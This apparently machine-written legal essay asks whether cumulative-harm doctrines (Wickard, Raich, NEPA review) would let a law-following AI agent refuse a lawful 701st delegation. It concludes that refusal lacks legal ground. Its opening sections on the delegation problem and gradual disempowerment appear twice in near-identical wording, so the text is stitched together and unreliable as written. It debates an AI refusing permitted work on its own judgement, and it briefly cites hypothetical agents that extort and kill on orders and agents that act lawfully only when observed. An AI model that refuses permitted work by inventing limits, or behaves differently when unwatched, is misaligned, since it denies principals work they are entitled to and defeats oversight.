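# Legal Doctrines for Cumulative Harm and the Delegation of Decisions to AI

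## The problem of many lawful delegations, and what a law-following AI is

A legal doctrine for cumulative harm is a rule under which a court or regulator judges one person's act together with similar acts by other people. Courts usually compare a single act with a rule and disregard what everyone else was doing. That works badly for harms that no one person causes, such as pollution from traffic or from fertiliser running into a river from a hundred farms. Each contribution looks harmless, or nearly so, when an inspector checks it alone. Legislators and judges have responded with various rules for adding contributions up, in fields as different as mortgage lending and beer supply.

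An AI agent is a software system that plans and carries out tasks on a computer for a person or body, its principal. A delegation occurs when a principal hands the agent a decision that a person used to make. Thousands of principals in one place can each delegate lawfully and for good reasons, and still leave few humans there in a position to decide much. Some legal scholars want AI agents that refuse to break the law. Would any legal doctrine that adds up small contributions allow or require such an agent to refuse one more delegation?

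### Gradual disempowerment

Most writing about catastrophic risk from AI describes a sudden event, in which an AI system seizes power or somebody misuses one to do great damage. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower route, in which nobody seizes power but people lose influence over society as AI replaces humans in many small steps.

Kulveit and colleagues see two reasons why economies, states and cultures serve human wants tolerably well today. People steer these systems on purpose, when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. The systems also need people to run at all. Pay for labour has made up around 60 per cent of US output for over a century, and consumers, who mostly earn their money by working, account for around 70 per cent of spending. Governments need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, all of whom can resist. An official can apply a harsh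 rule gently, and a soldier can refuse an order. As evidence that this need matters, Kulveit and colleagues cite states that live on oil revenue, where governments depend less on their citizens and can ignore them more easily. The need for human labour and judgement may do more than votes to keep these systems serving people, but people overlook it because no society has ever been without it.

AI could remove that need through a series of sensible steps. A firm that lets an agent choose its suppliers may get better choices, faster, while a rival that insists on close human supervision falls behind. A benefits office that lets an agent decide claims may pay them sooner and with less corruption. Nobody has to break a law, and customers and citizens benefit. Kulveit and colleagues expect the early stages to look like prosperity, with strong growth, less crime and better public services. Elections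 would continue, but politicians would increasingly turn to AI systems to learn what to enact, how to draft it and what existing law means. A citizen with a complaint would find fewer officials who understood the decision well enough to change it. In the extreme case, people could no longer secure even basic needs, because they would have neither the income nor the leverage to claim them.

Delegations that each benefit the organisation making them can together leave every organisation worse off. Suppose that each delegation saves an organisation $10,000 a year but also weakens a region's shared ability to catch and correct bad decisions, a loss worth $50,000 a year spread evenly over 1,000 organisations. An organisation that delegates gains $10,000 and bears only $50 of the resulting loss, so it delegates. Once all 1,000 have done so, each gains $10,000 a year and loses $50,000. More generally,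 with *n* organisations, and a private gain *b* and a shared loss *c* from each delegation, an organisation gains by delegating if *b* is greater than *c*/*n*, but the group loses if *c* is greater than *b*. When both conditions hold, organisations that each act in their own interest all end up worse off.

Nobody has measured *c* for AI delegation. If it is smaller than *b*, the delegations are beneficial in total as well as individually, and there is no problem to solve. *c* may also change as delegations accumulate. The first few hundred might not harm the region, because plenty of competent staff remain, while later ones might harm it a great deal. Kulveit and colleagues' open research questions include where such tipping points lie and how to tell an AI system that helps people decide from one that displaces them. Their argument is theoretical and relies on historical analogies, and it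 should be weighed accordingly.

There are two obvious objections to this argument. The first is that earlier machines also replaced workers, who moved on to other work and grew richer. Kulveit and colleagues reply that those machines took over narrow tasks, whereas AI competes with people across nearly all cognitive work, including the work they would otherwise move on to. The second objection is that the state can step in if the economy stops serving people. They reply that this shifts the burden to the state. A government that taxes AI profits and pays its citizens an income has repaired the economic damage, but it now needs very little from citizens who depend on it for everything. I think the first reply is sufficient. The second shows only that a rescue by the state could fail, and its force depends largely on how often that would happen.

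## The problem of many lawful delegations, and what a law-following AI is

A legal doctrine for cumulative harm is a rule under which a court or regulator judges one person's act together with similar acts by other people. Courts usually compare a single act with a rule and leave aside what everyone else was doing. That works badly for harms that many people cause together, such as traffic fumes or fertiliser running into a river from a hundred farms, because each contribution looks harmless, or nearly so, on its own. Legislators and judges have responded with various rules for adding contributions up, in fields as different as mortgage lending and beer supply.

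An AI agent is a software system that plans and carries out tasks on a computer for a person or body, its principal. A principal delegates when it hands the agent a decision that a person used to make. Thousands of principals can each delegate lawfully and for good reasons, and still leave the place where they operate with few humans in a position to decide much. Some legal scholars want AI agents that refuse to break the law. Would any doctrine that adds up small contributions allow, or oblige, such an agent to refuse one more delegation?

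### Gradual disempowerment

Most writing about catastrophic risk from AI imagines a sudden event, in which an AI system seizes power or somebody misuses one to do great damage. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a slower route, in which people lose influence over society because AI replaces them in many small steps, without any person or AI system seizing power.

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why economies, states and cultures serve human wants tolerably well today. People steer these systems on purpose, when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. The systems also need people to run. Pay for labour has made up around 60 per cent of US output for over a century, and consumers, who mostly earn their money by working, account for around 70 per cent of spending. Governments need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, all of whom can withhold some cooperation.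 An official can apply a harsh rule gently, and a soldier can refuse an order. As evidence that this need matters, the paper cites states that live on oil revenue, where governments depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. The need for human labour and judgement may do more than voting to keep these systems serving people, but people overlook it because no society has ever been without it.

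AI could remove that need gradually, through steps that are each sensible. A firm that lets an agent choose its suppliers may get better choices faster, while a rival that insists on close human supervision falls behind. A benefits office that delegates claims to an agent may pay them sooner and with less corruption. None of this requires breaking the law, and customers and citizens benefit. Kulveit and colleagues expect the early stages to look like prosperity, with strong growth, less crime and better public services. Elections would continue, but politicians would increasingly turn to AI systems to learn what to enact, how to draft it and what existing law means. A citizen with a complaint would find fewer officials who understood the decision well enough to change it. In the extreme case, people would struggle to meet even basic needs because they would have neither the income nor the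 leverage to secure them.

Organisations that each delegate in their own interest can all end up worse off. Suppose that each delegation saves the organisation making it $10,000 a year but weakens a region's shared ability to catch and correct bad decisions, a loss of $50,000 a year spread evenly over 1,000 organisations. An organisation that delegates gains $10,000 and bears only $50 of the loss it causes, so it delegates. Once all 1,000 have done so, each has gained $10,000 and lost $50,000. More generally, with *n* organisations, and a private gain *b* and a shared loss *c* from each delegation, an organisation gains by delegating when *b* is greater than *c*/*n*, but the group loses when *c* is greater than *b*.

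Nobody has measured *c* for AI delegation. If it is smaller than *b*, the delegations are beneficial in total as well as individually, and there is no problem to solve. It may also change as delegations accumulate. The first few hundred might do the region no harm, because plenty of competent staff remain, while later ones do a great deal. Kulveit and colleagues' open research questions include where such tipping points lie and how to distinguish AI systems that help people decide from those that displace them. Their argument is theoretical, with historical analogies, and should be weighed as such.

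One objection is that earlier machines also replaced workers, who moved on to other work and grew richer. Kulveit and colleagues answer that those machines took over narrow tasks, whereas AI competes with people across nearly all cognitive work, including the work they would otherwise move on to. Another objection is that the state can step in if the economy stops serving people. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this shifts the burden to the state. A government that taxes AI profits and pays its citizens an income repairs the economic damage, but it then depends on them for very little while they depend heavily on it. This shows that a rescue by the state could fail, but it is much harder to say whether it would.

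On this account, the drift can happen even when every AI system does exactly what its own instructions require, so better-behaved agents alone would not stop it. The concern is older than its name. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) had already listed the weakening of collective decision-making among the harms to expect.

Advice to governments now describes the same pattern. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) wrote *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* for Australia's industry department, about what goes wrong when agents from different organisations interact. Near the end of the August 2026 report, they observe that each handover to an agent can look reasonable and stay well controlled while the cumulative effect is gradual disempowerment. They add that markets do little to stop this because companies barely count losses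 such as the dignity of work, or people's power to direct their own lives, when assessing their risks. They treat the problem as outside the report's scope. They also note that some harms arise from many reasonable actions with no decisive contributor to pursue, but leave the question of how far existing doctrines reach to legal scholars and regulators.

### The 701st request

In a hypothetical region, 1,000 employers, lenders and public offices accept or reject residents' applications for jobs, loans and benefits. Human staff used to make these decisions, but 700 of the organisations have handed them to AI agents. Every hand-over was lawful. No statute reserved the decisions to humans, the agents do not discriminate, and applicants get answers faster than before. But the staff who once decided have left or lost practice, and few people in the region could still examine an agent's decision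 and overrule it. The 701st organisation now asks an AI agent to take over its decisions.

The number 700 has no special legal significance, and request 701 is no worse in itself than request 12 was. The agent may not know the total, since it works for one organisation and sees only that organisation's files. If it refuses, the principal may find another agent, and in the meantime some applicants wait longer. These are reasons for caution about refusal, and anyone who uses a doctrine to justify refusing has to address them.

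The law could give an agent a ground for refusing in two ways. It might forbid the *organisation* to delegate, in which case the agent would be declining to take part in its principal's breach. Or it might place a duty directly on the *agent*. The second way needs some explanation, because until recently almost nobody thought software could owe duties.

### Law-following AI

*Law-Following AI*, a 2025 article in the *Fordham Law Review* by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, proposes that AI agents should be designed to follow the law. A law-following AI is loyal to its principal within the limits of the law. It refuses actions that would break the laws it is required to follow, even when the principal asks for them. It also refuses to use illegal means to a lawful end. The article contrasts such agents with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it would do the principal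 more harm than good, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid being stopped by the police.

O'Keefe and colleagues introduce the term "legal actor" to make sense of an agent that obeys or breaks the law. An entity is a legal actor if the law attributes actions to it and imposes duties on it. It need not have any rights. The reverse is already familiar in law, since young children and people in a coma have legally protected interests but few or no duties. Slavery is a precedent for duties without rights, which O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge and reject as a model. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds less troubling precedents in financial and property law. Spanish investment funds and communities of flat owners, and authorised unit trusts in Britain, are not legal persons, yet they have their own tax identity and separate assets, and claimants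 or regulators can pursue them.

Two hypothetical stories in the article illustrate the harms its proposal is meant to prevent. In the first, criminals tell an AI agent to find people who have made money in cryptocurrency, and it fabricates sexual images of a 16-year-old boy and extorts $90,000 from him. In the second, a president trailing in the polls orders a team of military AI agents to kill her opponent, and they hack his campaign bus and drive it off a bridge. Human subordinates might have refused such orders. O'Keefe and colleagues worry most about AI agents in government, because officials are often immune from lawsuits and punishment after the fact does little to restrain them. They would require proof that an agent follows the law before a government may deploy it in sensitive work.

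In both stories, a single act is wrong by itself, so a court could condemn it without adding it to others. The 701st request is different because the harm comes from many lawful delegations together, and it could arise even if all 700 agents in the region were model law-following AIs. The article does not claim to address this problem. It is about crime and the abuse of state power, and it mentions economic upheaval from AI as a serious risk but leaves it to others. It does not argue that governments should hold back from using agents, and one of its open questions is how to write the requirement so that governments can adopt them quickly.

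O'Keefe and colleagues also give far more weight to central parts of criminal and constitutional law and basic tort law (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence) than to specialised fields, and they think obeying every law may be too burdensome. They leave open which laws an agent should follow and how strictly, partly because of a known objection to perfect enforcement. This is awkward for the 701st request, because many of the rules that add up small contributions belong to environmental, financial or competition law, and an agent that follows only the core laws might never consult them.

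Even when the relevant law is on the list, the agent still has to decide what that law requires. It could rely on its own reading, but O'Keefe and colleagues fear that a capable agent might reach radically unorthodox conclusions and act on them, which could unsettle the legal order. They find it more appealing to have the agent predict how a court would decide and act accordingly. The prediction has to be honest. US federal judges do something similar when they apply the law of a state whose courts have not settled a point. They estimate how the state's highest court would rule, and they may not base that estimate on a judge taking bribes. Likewise, an agent could not treat a breach as lawful because it expected to hide the evidence. One of the method's limits is that some rules rarely reach a court.

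If the agent judges legality by predicting how courts would rule, and no court would find anything wrong with the 701st delegation, it has no legal ground to refuse, however worrying the total. Hernandez Delgado's criticism applies if the agent instead objects that 701 delegations offend the spirit of a constitution that assumes human officials. An agent that follows only the letter of the law can satisfy the words while defeating their purpose, but one that follows the spirit needs moral and social judgement of its own, which brings back the disputes about values that the proposal was supposed to avoid. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, give the legitimacy of democratically enacted law as a major advantage over extralegal moral principles. An agent that invented its own ceiling on delegation would forfeit that advantage, so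 it needs a rule that human lawmakers or judges have already made.

Hernandez Delgado also raises the technical doubt that an agent may behave lawfully when tested but unlawfully when unobserved. This is a serious problem for the whole proposal, but it does not affect what the law would require of an agent that did obey it.

### Small decisions and accumulative harm

Economists and philosophers studied the underlying puzzle long before AI agents existed. In *The tyranny of small decisions* (1966), the economist Alfred Kahn asked what happens when many purchases add up to a large outcome that no buyer had in mind. Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) quotes his core argument. If a hundred consumers each choose *x*, and the market responds with *X*, which equals 100*x*, it does not follow that the same consumers would have voted for *X* if asked.

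Kahn's example was the passenger railway to Ithaca, a small town in upstate New York. Travellers took the car, the bus or the plane when it suited them, and the trains stopped for lack of passengers. Yet the train had been the one reliable way in or out in bad weather, and people who seldom rode it might have paid something to keep it. The railway company added up the fares, but these left out what the service was worth as a backup. The region with 700 delegations is in a similar position, except that no one even keeps a total. Each organisation chose an agent for its own files, and no one asked the residents whether they wanted a region in which hardly anybody could overrule an agent.

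Kahn explains how separate choices can add up to an unwanted result, but he does not show that any single traveller did wrong by driving. A law-following AI needs something closer to an account of when a single act is wrong. Joel Feinberg, a philosopher of law, discussed this problem in *Harm to Others* (1984) as "accumulative harm". Kernohan's *Rights against Polluters* restates the definition as harm that many people's actions cause together, though no single person's action would have been enough to cause it. For example, the exhaust from a whole city's cars can make the air unhealthy even though one car's exhaust hurts nobody. If the state may forbid only harmful acts, it seems to have no case against any particular driver, but if it forbids every contribution to the harm, it has to ban driving.

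Feinberg's solution requires an authority to decide how much exhaust the air can take and divide that amount among the contributors through licences or other limits. A contributor can act wrongfully by exceeding its share only once the shares are set, and a court can then find it in the wrong without proving that its car made anybody ill. On the related question of remedies, Kernohan argues that theories of individual rights cannot justify protection against harms that are both public and accumulative, so pollution regulation should aim to prevent harm to people's interests instead.

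Feinberg's account favours the principal making the 701st request. No authority has set how much delegation the region can bear or given organisation 701 a share of it. An agent that refused because of the total would be both setting the quota and enforcing it. The agent should accept unless an existing body of law already allots shares or deals with cumulative harm without allotting them.

### Five questions

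Whether any body of law does so depends on five things, and a scheme for car exhaust shows how ordinary the answers can be.

| Question | Car exhaust under a licensing scheme | The 701st request |
|---|---|---|
| Who adds up? | An environmental agency | Nobody so far |
| What is counted? | Pollutant from all vehicles | Perhaps delegations, perhaps the staff still able to overrule an agent |
| Where does the threshold lie? | At the limit the agency sets for the air | Unknown |
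| Who bears the duty? | The driver or the car maker | Possibly the organisation, the agent or the agent's developer |
| What must one contributor do? | Keep each car within its limit | Nothing beyond the ordinary law |

The last row determines whether an AI agent could refuse the 701st request on legal grounds. It could do so only if the law required this particular contributor to stop at this point in the count. But a court may add up a thousand contributions solely to confirm that a legislature has power to act, leaving every contributor free to continue in the meantime. A regulator may want a report, a payment or a reserve of capital, and an organisation can supply all of these and still go ahead with the delegation.

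## Home-grown wheat and cannabis: aggregation under the US Commerce Clause

The Commerce Clause of the US Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce "among the several States". Congress may pass only laws that rest on one of its listed powers, so its authority over what people do at home often depends on whether the activity affects trade between states.

State legislatures do not have this difficulty because they hold what American lawyers call the police power, a general authority to legislate for health, safety and welfare. Congress has no equivalent. One household's crop has no measurable effect on trade between states, but in 1942 the Supreme Court let the government rely on the combined effect of many households' crops.

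### Filburn's wheat

The Supreme Court's *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942) concerned Roscoe Filburn, who owned a small farm in Ohio and sold milk, poultry and eggs. He also grew a little winter wheat. He sold some of it, fed some to his animals, ground some into flour for the household and kept the rest for seed.

The United States had more wheat than it could sell, and Congress wanted to raise the price by limiting supply. Under the Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1938, the Secretary of Agriculture set a national acreage each year, which officials divided among the states, then the counties, then the farms. When the surplus was large enough, binding quotas applied unless more than a third of the farmers voting opposed them. In 1941, 81 per cent voted in favour. Feinberg proposed the same kind of scheme for car exhaust.

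Filburn's allotment for the 1941 crop was 11.1 acres, and officials notified him of it before he sowed and again before he harvested. He sowed 23 acres. The extra 11.9 acres yielded 239 bushels, and the penalty of 49 cents a bushel came to $117.11. He refused to pay and sued, arguing that growing and eating wheat on one's own farm was a local matter and that any effect on trade between states was at most "indirect".

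Justice Robert Jackson, writing for the Court, based the decision on what home-grown wheat did to the market rather than on labels such as "production" and "indirect". He relied on a summary of the industry that both sides had accepted. The amount of wheat that farmers used on their own farms varied by more than 20 per cent of average production, which made it the least predictable part of demand. This wheat could hold prices down because farmers might sell it when prices rose and, even if they never sold any, had no need to buy. Congress wanted higher prices, and farmers who kept to the programme were getting about $1.16 a bushel when the world price was 40 cents.

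The remaining objection was that one farmer made no difference. Jackson accepted that Filburn's effect on demand might be trivial, but held that Congress could still regulate him because his contribution, "taken together with that of many others similarly situated, is far from trivial". A drop of 239 bushels in national demand is negligible, but if 100,000 farms each grew that much for themselves, market demand would fall by 23.9 million bushels. Jackson also observed that the government could control total supply only by controlling individual supplies. If each farmer could win an exemption by showing that his own field was small, the programme would fail.

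### Cannabis grown at home

Angel Raich and Diane Monson used home-grown cannabis as medicine in California, which state law allowed but the federal Controlled Substances Act banned (Justia's summary of *Gonzales v. Raich*, 2005). In August 2002 federal agents seized and destroyed Monson's six plants. The two women sued, arguing that they sold nothing and that the cannabis never left California (FindLaw), but they lost by six votes to three.

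The majority treated cannabis much as Jackson had treated wheat. Plants grown for personal use might end up in the illegal market, and agents could not easily tell a Californian plant from one grown elsewhere. Exempting home growers could therefore leave a large gap in the federal ban. The Supreme Court (2005) required only that Congress have a "rational basis" for thinking that home growing, taken in the aggregate, affected interstate trade, not proof that it did.

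This lenient test leaves Congress to add up the effects, and judges check only that its conclusion is plausible. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor objected in dissent that nobody had shown medical home growers to have any discernible effect on the national drug market. *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (Alt, Grossman and Shapiro, 2026) makes the same objection. Its account is partisan, since it was written by lawyers asking the Court to overrule *Raich*, but its contrast between the guesswork in *Raich* and the agreed facts in *Wickard* is fair.

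### Acts that Congress may not add up

The Court has limited what Congress can aggregate. In *United States v. Lopez* (1995), it struck down a federal ban on carrying guns near schools. The government had argued that guns lead to crime and worse schooling, which in turn damage the national economy. The justices refused "to pile inference upon inference" and held that having a gun in a school zone was not an economic activity.

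*United States v. Morrison* (2000) concerned a statute that let victims of gender-motivated violence sue their attackers in federal court. This time Congress had made detailed findings about the cost of such violence to the economy. The Court still struck the provision down, reasoning that if Congress could regulate any act whose effects eventually reached interstate trade, it could regulate nearly every crime, and little would remain for the states alone. It added that it had upheld federal regulation of activity within one state only where the activity was economic.

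Five years later, the majority in *Raich* had to explain why cannabis plants were different from guns. It used a 1966 dictionary's definition of economics, "the production, distribution, and consumption of commodities", which covered growing cannabis. O'Connor replied that the definition would cover all productive human activity, and Justice Clarence Thomas thought Congress could now regulate virtually anything. They were right that the definition is very broad, since it would seem to include growing a tomato plant at home. *Wickard* had a narrower effect in practice because Congress had exempted small wheat growers from the quotas.

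*National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (*NFIB*, 2012) added a different limit. Congress had required most Americans to have health insurance. Together, the millions of people without it affect the market, because hospitals treat them and pass on the cost. Chief Justice John Roberts and the four dissenters nevertheless agreed that the commerce power did not support the requirement. Congress may regulate people who are active in a market, but it may not order others to enter it because their combined inaction affects it. The requirement survived only because a different majority treated the payment for going uninsured as a tax.

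### The home-distilling cases of 2026

The Court now has a chance to reconsider this line of cases in a dispute over hobby distilling. Federal law has banned distilling spirits at home since 1868, with penalties of up to five years in prison and a $10,000 fine. In April 2026, two federal appeals courts reached opposite conclusions about the ban within eleven days.

The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, struck down the ban on home distilling. Its opinion in *McNutt v. US Department of Justice* (FindLaw) rejects the government's claim that the ban protects the federal tax on spirits. The judges reasoned that the ban reduces revenue because it stops people from making what Congress taxes. The Sixth Circuit's *Ream v. U.S. Dep't of the Treasury* (2026) upheld the ban against John Ream, an Ohio brewer who wants to make whisky at home and says he would gladly pay the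 tax. The judges answered that for every home distiller who paid, many others would not, and that the ban moves drinkers from untaxed spirits to taxed ones. This is aggregation again, but under the taxing power. Ream's willingness to pay did not help him because the court considered him together with everyone else who might set up a still.

Neither appeals court ruled on the commerce power. The trial court in Texas had held that the ban exceeded it. Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, observed that an appeal on that ground could produce one of the most consequential modern decisions on the clause. But according to Alt and colleagues, the government dropped its commerce argument on appeal. The law professor Ilya Somin (2026), in *Fifth Circuit Strikes Down Federal Law Banning Home Alcohol Distilleries*, saw the lack of a commerce ruling as a limit on the importance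 of the Fifth Circuit's ruling.

On 19 October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to review the Fifth Circuit's decision. The distillers have until 13 January 2027 to file their brief, according to the docket for *Department of Justice, et al., Petitioner v. Scott McNutt, et al* (2026). Kunzelman (2026), in *Supreme Court agrees to review a Reconstruction-era ban on distilling spirits*, reports that the government urged the justices to avoid the commerce question. They could settle the case on the tax power alone and leave *Raich* as it is. If they reach the commerce power, the ban might survive. The Congressional Research Service's *Fifth and Sixth Circuits Divided on Whether the Necessary and Proper Clause* (2026) suggests a court could uphold it as part of a comprehensive scheme for the interstate alcohol market, which is close to the reasoning in *Raich*.

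A ruling against *Raich* would reduce what Congress may forbid, but it would not strengthen the case for using aggregation as a reason to refuse a delegation, because even the broadest version of the doctrine places no duty on a contributor.

### A power to regulate is not a prohibition

To show that a farmer has broken federal law, the government needs two separate premises:

1. Congress may regulate this kind of activity, because all the instances of it together substantially affect interstate commerce.
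2. Congress has passed a statute that forbids or penalises what this farmer did.

Aggregation supports only Congress's power to regulate. Filburn owed $117.11 because he had exceeded a quota set under a statute. The Commerce Clause mattered only because the statute would have been invalid without it, and he would then have owed nothing.

Filburn's own crop shows that the duty depended entirely on the statute. When he sowed it, the penalty was 15 cents a bushel and applied only to excess wheat that a farmer "marketed", which included feeding it to animals whose products he sold. Excess wheat that he baked into his own bread carried no penalty. In May 1941, before the harvest, Congress raised the penalty to 49 cents and extended it to all excess wheat. This more than tripled Filburn's liability, although neither the Commerce Clause nor the effect of home-grown wheat on prices had changed since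 he sowed the crop.

The amended statute also exempted any farm with no more than fifteen acres of wheat. A neighbour with fourteen acres could eat the whole crop and owe nothing, though that wheat counted toward the same national total. Filburn could have avoided the penalty by storing the excess or giving it to the government. He could also have cut it for hay, because the penalty fell due only on threshing. None of these rules follows from the fact that home-grown wheat has a large combined effect.

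Someone might still argue that an AI agent should apply *Wickard* to itself. The Constitution is the highest law in the United States, and O'Keefe and colleagues give constitutional law a central place in what a law-following AI should obey. The Supreme Court considered Filburn's wheat together with that of other farmers like him, so perhaps an agent should add up all delegations similar to its own and refuse if the total is substantial.

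The argument is mistaken because the Commerce Clause allows Congress to act but does not require it to. As Jackson recounts in his opinion, Congress legislated little under the clause for nearly a century, until the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887. Farmers who grew grain to feed their own families in those years broke no federal commerce rule, whatever their combined effect on the price of grain.

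The clause can make some conduct unlawful even without a statute from Congress. Courts have long held that it prevents states from discriminating against interstate trade or burdening it too heavily. But this restraint applies to state laws and policies, so it does not cover a private lender that delegates its loan decisions. A state benefits office could in theory violate it, but only by favouring local businesses or obstructing outside ones, and using an agent to decide residents' claims does neither.

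A "substantial effect" also need not be harmful. Home-grown wheat tended to keep prices low, which people buying bread might have welcomed. It counted against Filburn only because Congress had decided to raise prices. Jackson wrote that the plan's wisdom and fairness were not for the Court to judge, and that Congress should settle such conflicts of interest. An agent that treated every large combined effect as a wrong would have to condemn ordinary shopping, which has a large combined effect on interstate trade.

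The total also does not identify who should stop. Jackson's reasoning about prices counted all the wheat in the country, including wheat from farmers who kept within their allotments. If a substantial total made each contribution unlawful, those farmers would have broken the law too. Filburn differed from them because he exceeded his allotment of 11.1 acres. An AI agent would have to invent such a limit for itself, without a vote like the one the farmers held. It also could not use the lenient test from *Raich*, because judges apply that test out of deference to an elected legislature. An agent that predicts how a court would rule should therefore predict that Filburn would have won if there had been no statute.

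One lesson of *Wickard* for a law-following AI is that, once a valid statute covers an act, the agent cannot excuse a breach by saying that its own contribution is too small to matter. The duty comes from the statute, and aggregation only rules out that excuse. An agent running Filburn's farm in 1941 should have kept to the allotment, or else stored the excess or paid the penalty. An agent asked to tend Monson's six plants would have had to refuse if its designers had included federal drug law among the laws it must follow, because Congress had banned the plants outright.

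### The 701st request under the commerce power

Congress could probably regulate the 701st delegation. Hiring and lending are economic activities by any ordinary definition, and the organisations in the region would often buy their agents from companies that trade across state lines. One more purchase may have no visible effect on the market for agents or on the demand for staff. Under *Wickard*, Congress could count it with the other 700 and with every similar purchase in the country. Under *Raich*, Congress would need only a rational basis for believing that their combined effect on interstate commerce was substantial.

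Drafting would matter, however. A statute about firms that buy or use agents would regulate economic activity. If Congress instead claimed to regulate "the loss of human influence", its lawyers would have to argue that fewer human decisions weaken institutions and that weaker institutions affect interstate trade. *Morrison* suggests that a court would reject such a long chain of reasoning. *NFIB* raises a further problem if Congress tried to preserve human judgement by ordering residents to train as loan officers, because that would force people into a market they had not entered. Requiring a firm that uses an agent to keep trained reviewers would be much safer. It is harder to say whether the commerce power covers the public offices, because deciding a benefits claim is less clearly economic than making a loan, and federal control of a state office would raise a separate dispute about the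 independence of the states.

Suppose Congress did pass a valid law capping such delegations at 700 in the region. The 701st organisation would then be in Filburn's position, about to exceed a quota, and an agent required to follow the law would have to refuse. Neither could avoid the law by showing that one more delegation changes nothing. Financial regulators similarly turn limits on a total into limits on single mortgages. A state legislature could pass a similar law under its police power without having to aggregate anything to justify it.

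In the hypothetical region, neither Congress nor the state has passed such a law. The 701st delegation is therefore still lawful, no matter how large the combined effect of all 701, and an agent could not rely on *Wickard* to justify refusing it.

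## Cumulative effects in environmental review: the US statute and the Dutch nitrogen ruling

Environmental law, unlike the Commerce Clause, often requires officials to consider what other people's projects are doing to the same river, forest or air before they approve a new one. In the United States, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1969 has long made them study the combined effect. The European Union's Habitats Directive of 1992 goes further and forbids officials to approve a project unless they have ruled out harm to a protected site. When the highest Dutch administrative court enforced the directive against nitrogen pollution in 2019, thousands of projects stopped, including many that would have added only a few grams of nitrogen a year to each hectare of protected land.

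### How a NEPA review works

NEPA applies to federal agencies. Suppose a developer needs a federal permit to fill two acres of marsh for a warehouse. The agency works through up to four steps, most of which the Congressional Research Service's *H.R. 4776, Standardizing Permitting and Expediting Economic Development Act (SPEED Act)* outlines:

1. The agency decides whether it is about to take a "major Federal action". Granting a permit can count, as can building or funding something. A private project that needs no federal permit or money falls outside the statute.
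2. It checks its categorical exclusions, which are kinds of action that normally have no significant effect on the environment. If the permit belongs to one of them, the review ends.
3. If the agency expects no significant effect, or does not know, it writes a fairly short environmental assessment. This leads either to a finding of no significant impact or to a full study.
4. If the effects are significant, the agency writes an environmental impact statement, which describes them and compares the project with alternatives, including doing nothing. Agencies have traditionally published a draft for comment before deciding.

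In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House body that oversees NEPA, issued regulations for all federal agencies. The regulations defined a cumulative impact as the combined impact of a project and other past, present and reasonably foreseeable actions, whoever takes them. Such impacts could result from "individually minor but collectively significant actions taking place over a period of time".

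Suppose the marsh once covered 1,000 acres. Earlier owners have filled 400, and other developers plan to fill another 100. The warehouse would fill two acres, or 0.2 per cent of the original marsh, which sounds negligible on its own. Under the 1978 definition, the agency had to consider how losing all 502 acres, about half the marsh, would affect fish and flood protection. The regulations also barred agencies from making a large project look insignificant by dividing it into small parts.

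### Study without refusal

The Sierra Club, an environmental group, wanted the Interior Department to study coal development across the Northern Great Plains (parts of Wyoming, Montana and the Dakotas) before allowing more mining there. In *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976), the Supreme Court declined to require a regional study. NEPA calls for an impact statement when an agency makes a proposal, and the department had proposed individual mines and a national coal programme but no plan for the region. But the Court also held that an agency must consider related proposals together when they are pending at the same time and will have a combined effect on a region. It left largely to the agency the judgment of which proposals are related and how far the region extends.

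*Kleppe* therefore required agencies to consider the combined effects of pending proposals, but it did not require anyone to study a regional trend in its own right. Like coal development in the region, the 700 delegations are a trend that no public body has proposed.

Under NEPA, an agency may approve a project even if its study predicts severe environmental harm. *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989) concerned a planned ski resort in Washington state that threatened a herd of mule deer. The Supreme Court explained that NEPA "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action", so the Forest Service could have approved the resort even if it expected to lose the whole herd, provided it had first done the study properly.

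A duty to study can still change what gets built. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, which tracks changes to NEPA, notes many instances in which information about a project's design or alternatives improved the agency's decision. An official who must publish the 502-acre figure may ask for a smaller warehouse. Opponents also gain time to organise and facts to use in lawsuits under stricter statutes.

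### What remains of cumulative review in the United States

The requirement to add up effects was never very secure, and it has shrunk sharply since early 2025. The first Trump administration removed the definition of cumulative impact in 2020, and the Biden administration restored it in 2022. Congress amended NEPA in 2023 to require review of the reasonably foreseeable effects "of the proposed agency action", and Mondaq's *Top 10 Changes in the Debt Ceiling Deal's NEPA Reforms* suggested that these words narrowed the old definition.

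*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (May 2025) concerned a planned railway of roughly 88 miles in Utah that would carry crude oil to the national rail network. A federal appeals court had set aside the railway's approval because the impact statement said too little about extra drilling at one end of the journey and extra refining at the other. The Supreme Court reversed without dissent. It held that NEPA does not require agencies to study the effects of projects separate in time or place from the one under review, and that courts owe agencies "substantial deference" on what a review should cover.

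The extra drilling was an indirect effect, because the railway would have encouraged it. Cumulative effects involve other projects that may go ahead anyway and burden the same place. But the majority's reasoning about separate projects could cover many cumulative effects too. Three justices agreed with the result on the narrower ground that the railway regulator had no authority to reject the line because of what other companies might do with the oil. In their view, an agency need not study a harm it could not lawfully act on.

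The Council on Environmental Quality was meanwhile rescinding its NEPA regulations. It told agencies in February 2025 that the text of NEPA never uses the term "cumulative effects", and it completed the rescission on 8 January 2026. The following month the Interior Department, the defendant in *Kleppe*, rescinded more than 80 per cent of its own NEPA regulations. According to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations*, the rescinded regulations included the requirement to analyse direct, indirect and cumulative effects.

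*Kleppe* is still formally good law. The Court decided it two years before the 1978 regulations, so its rule about related proposals comes from the statute and does not depend on them. An agency that ignored cumulative effects today might still lose a lawsuit, but I don't expect that to happen often because judges now owe agencies so much deference.

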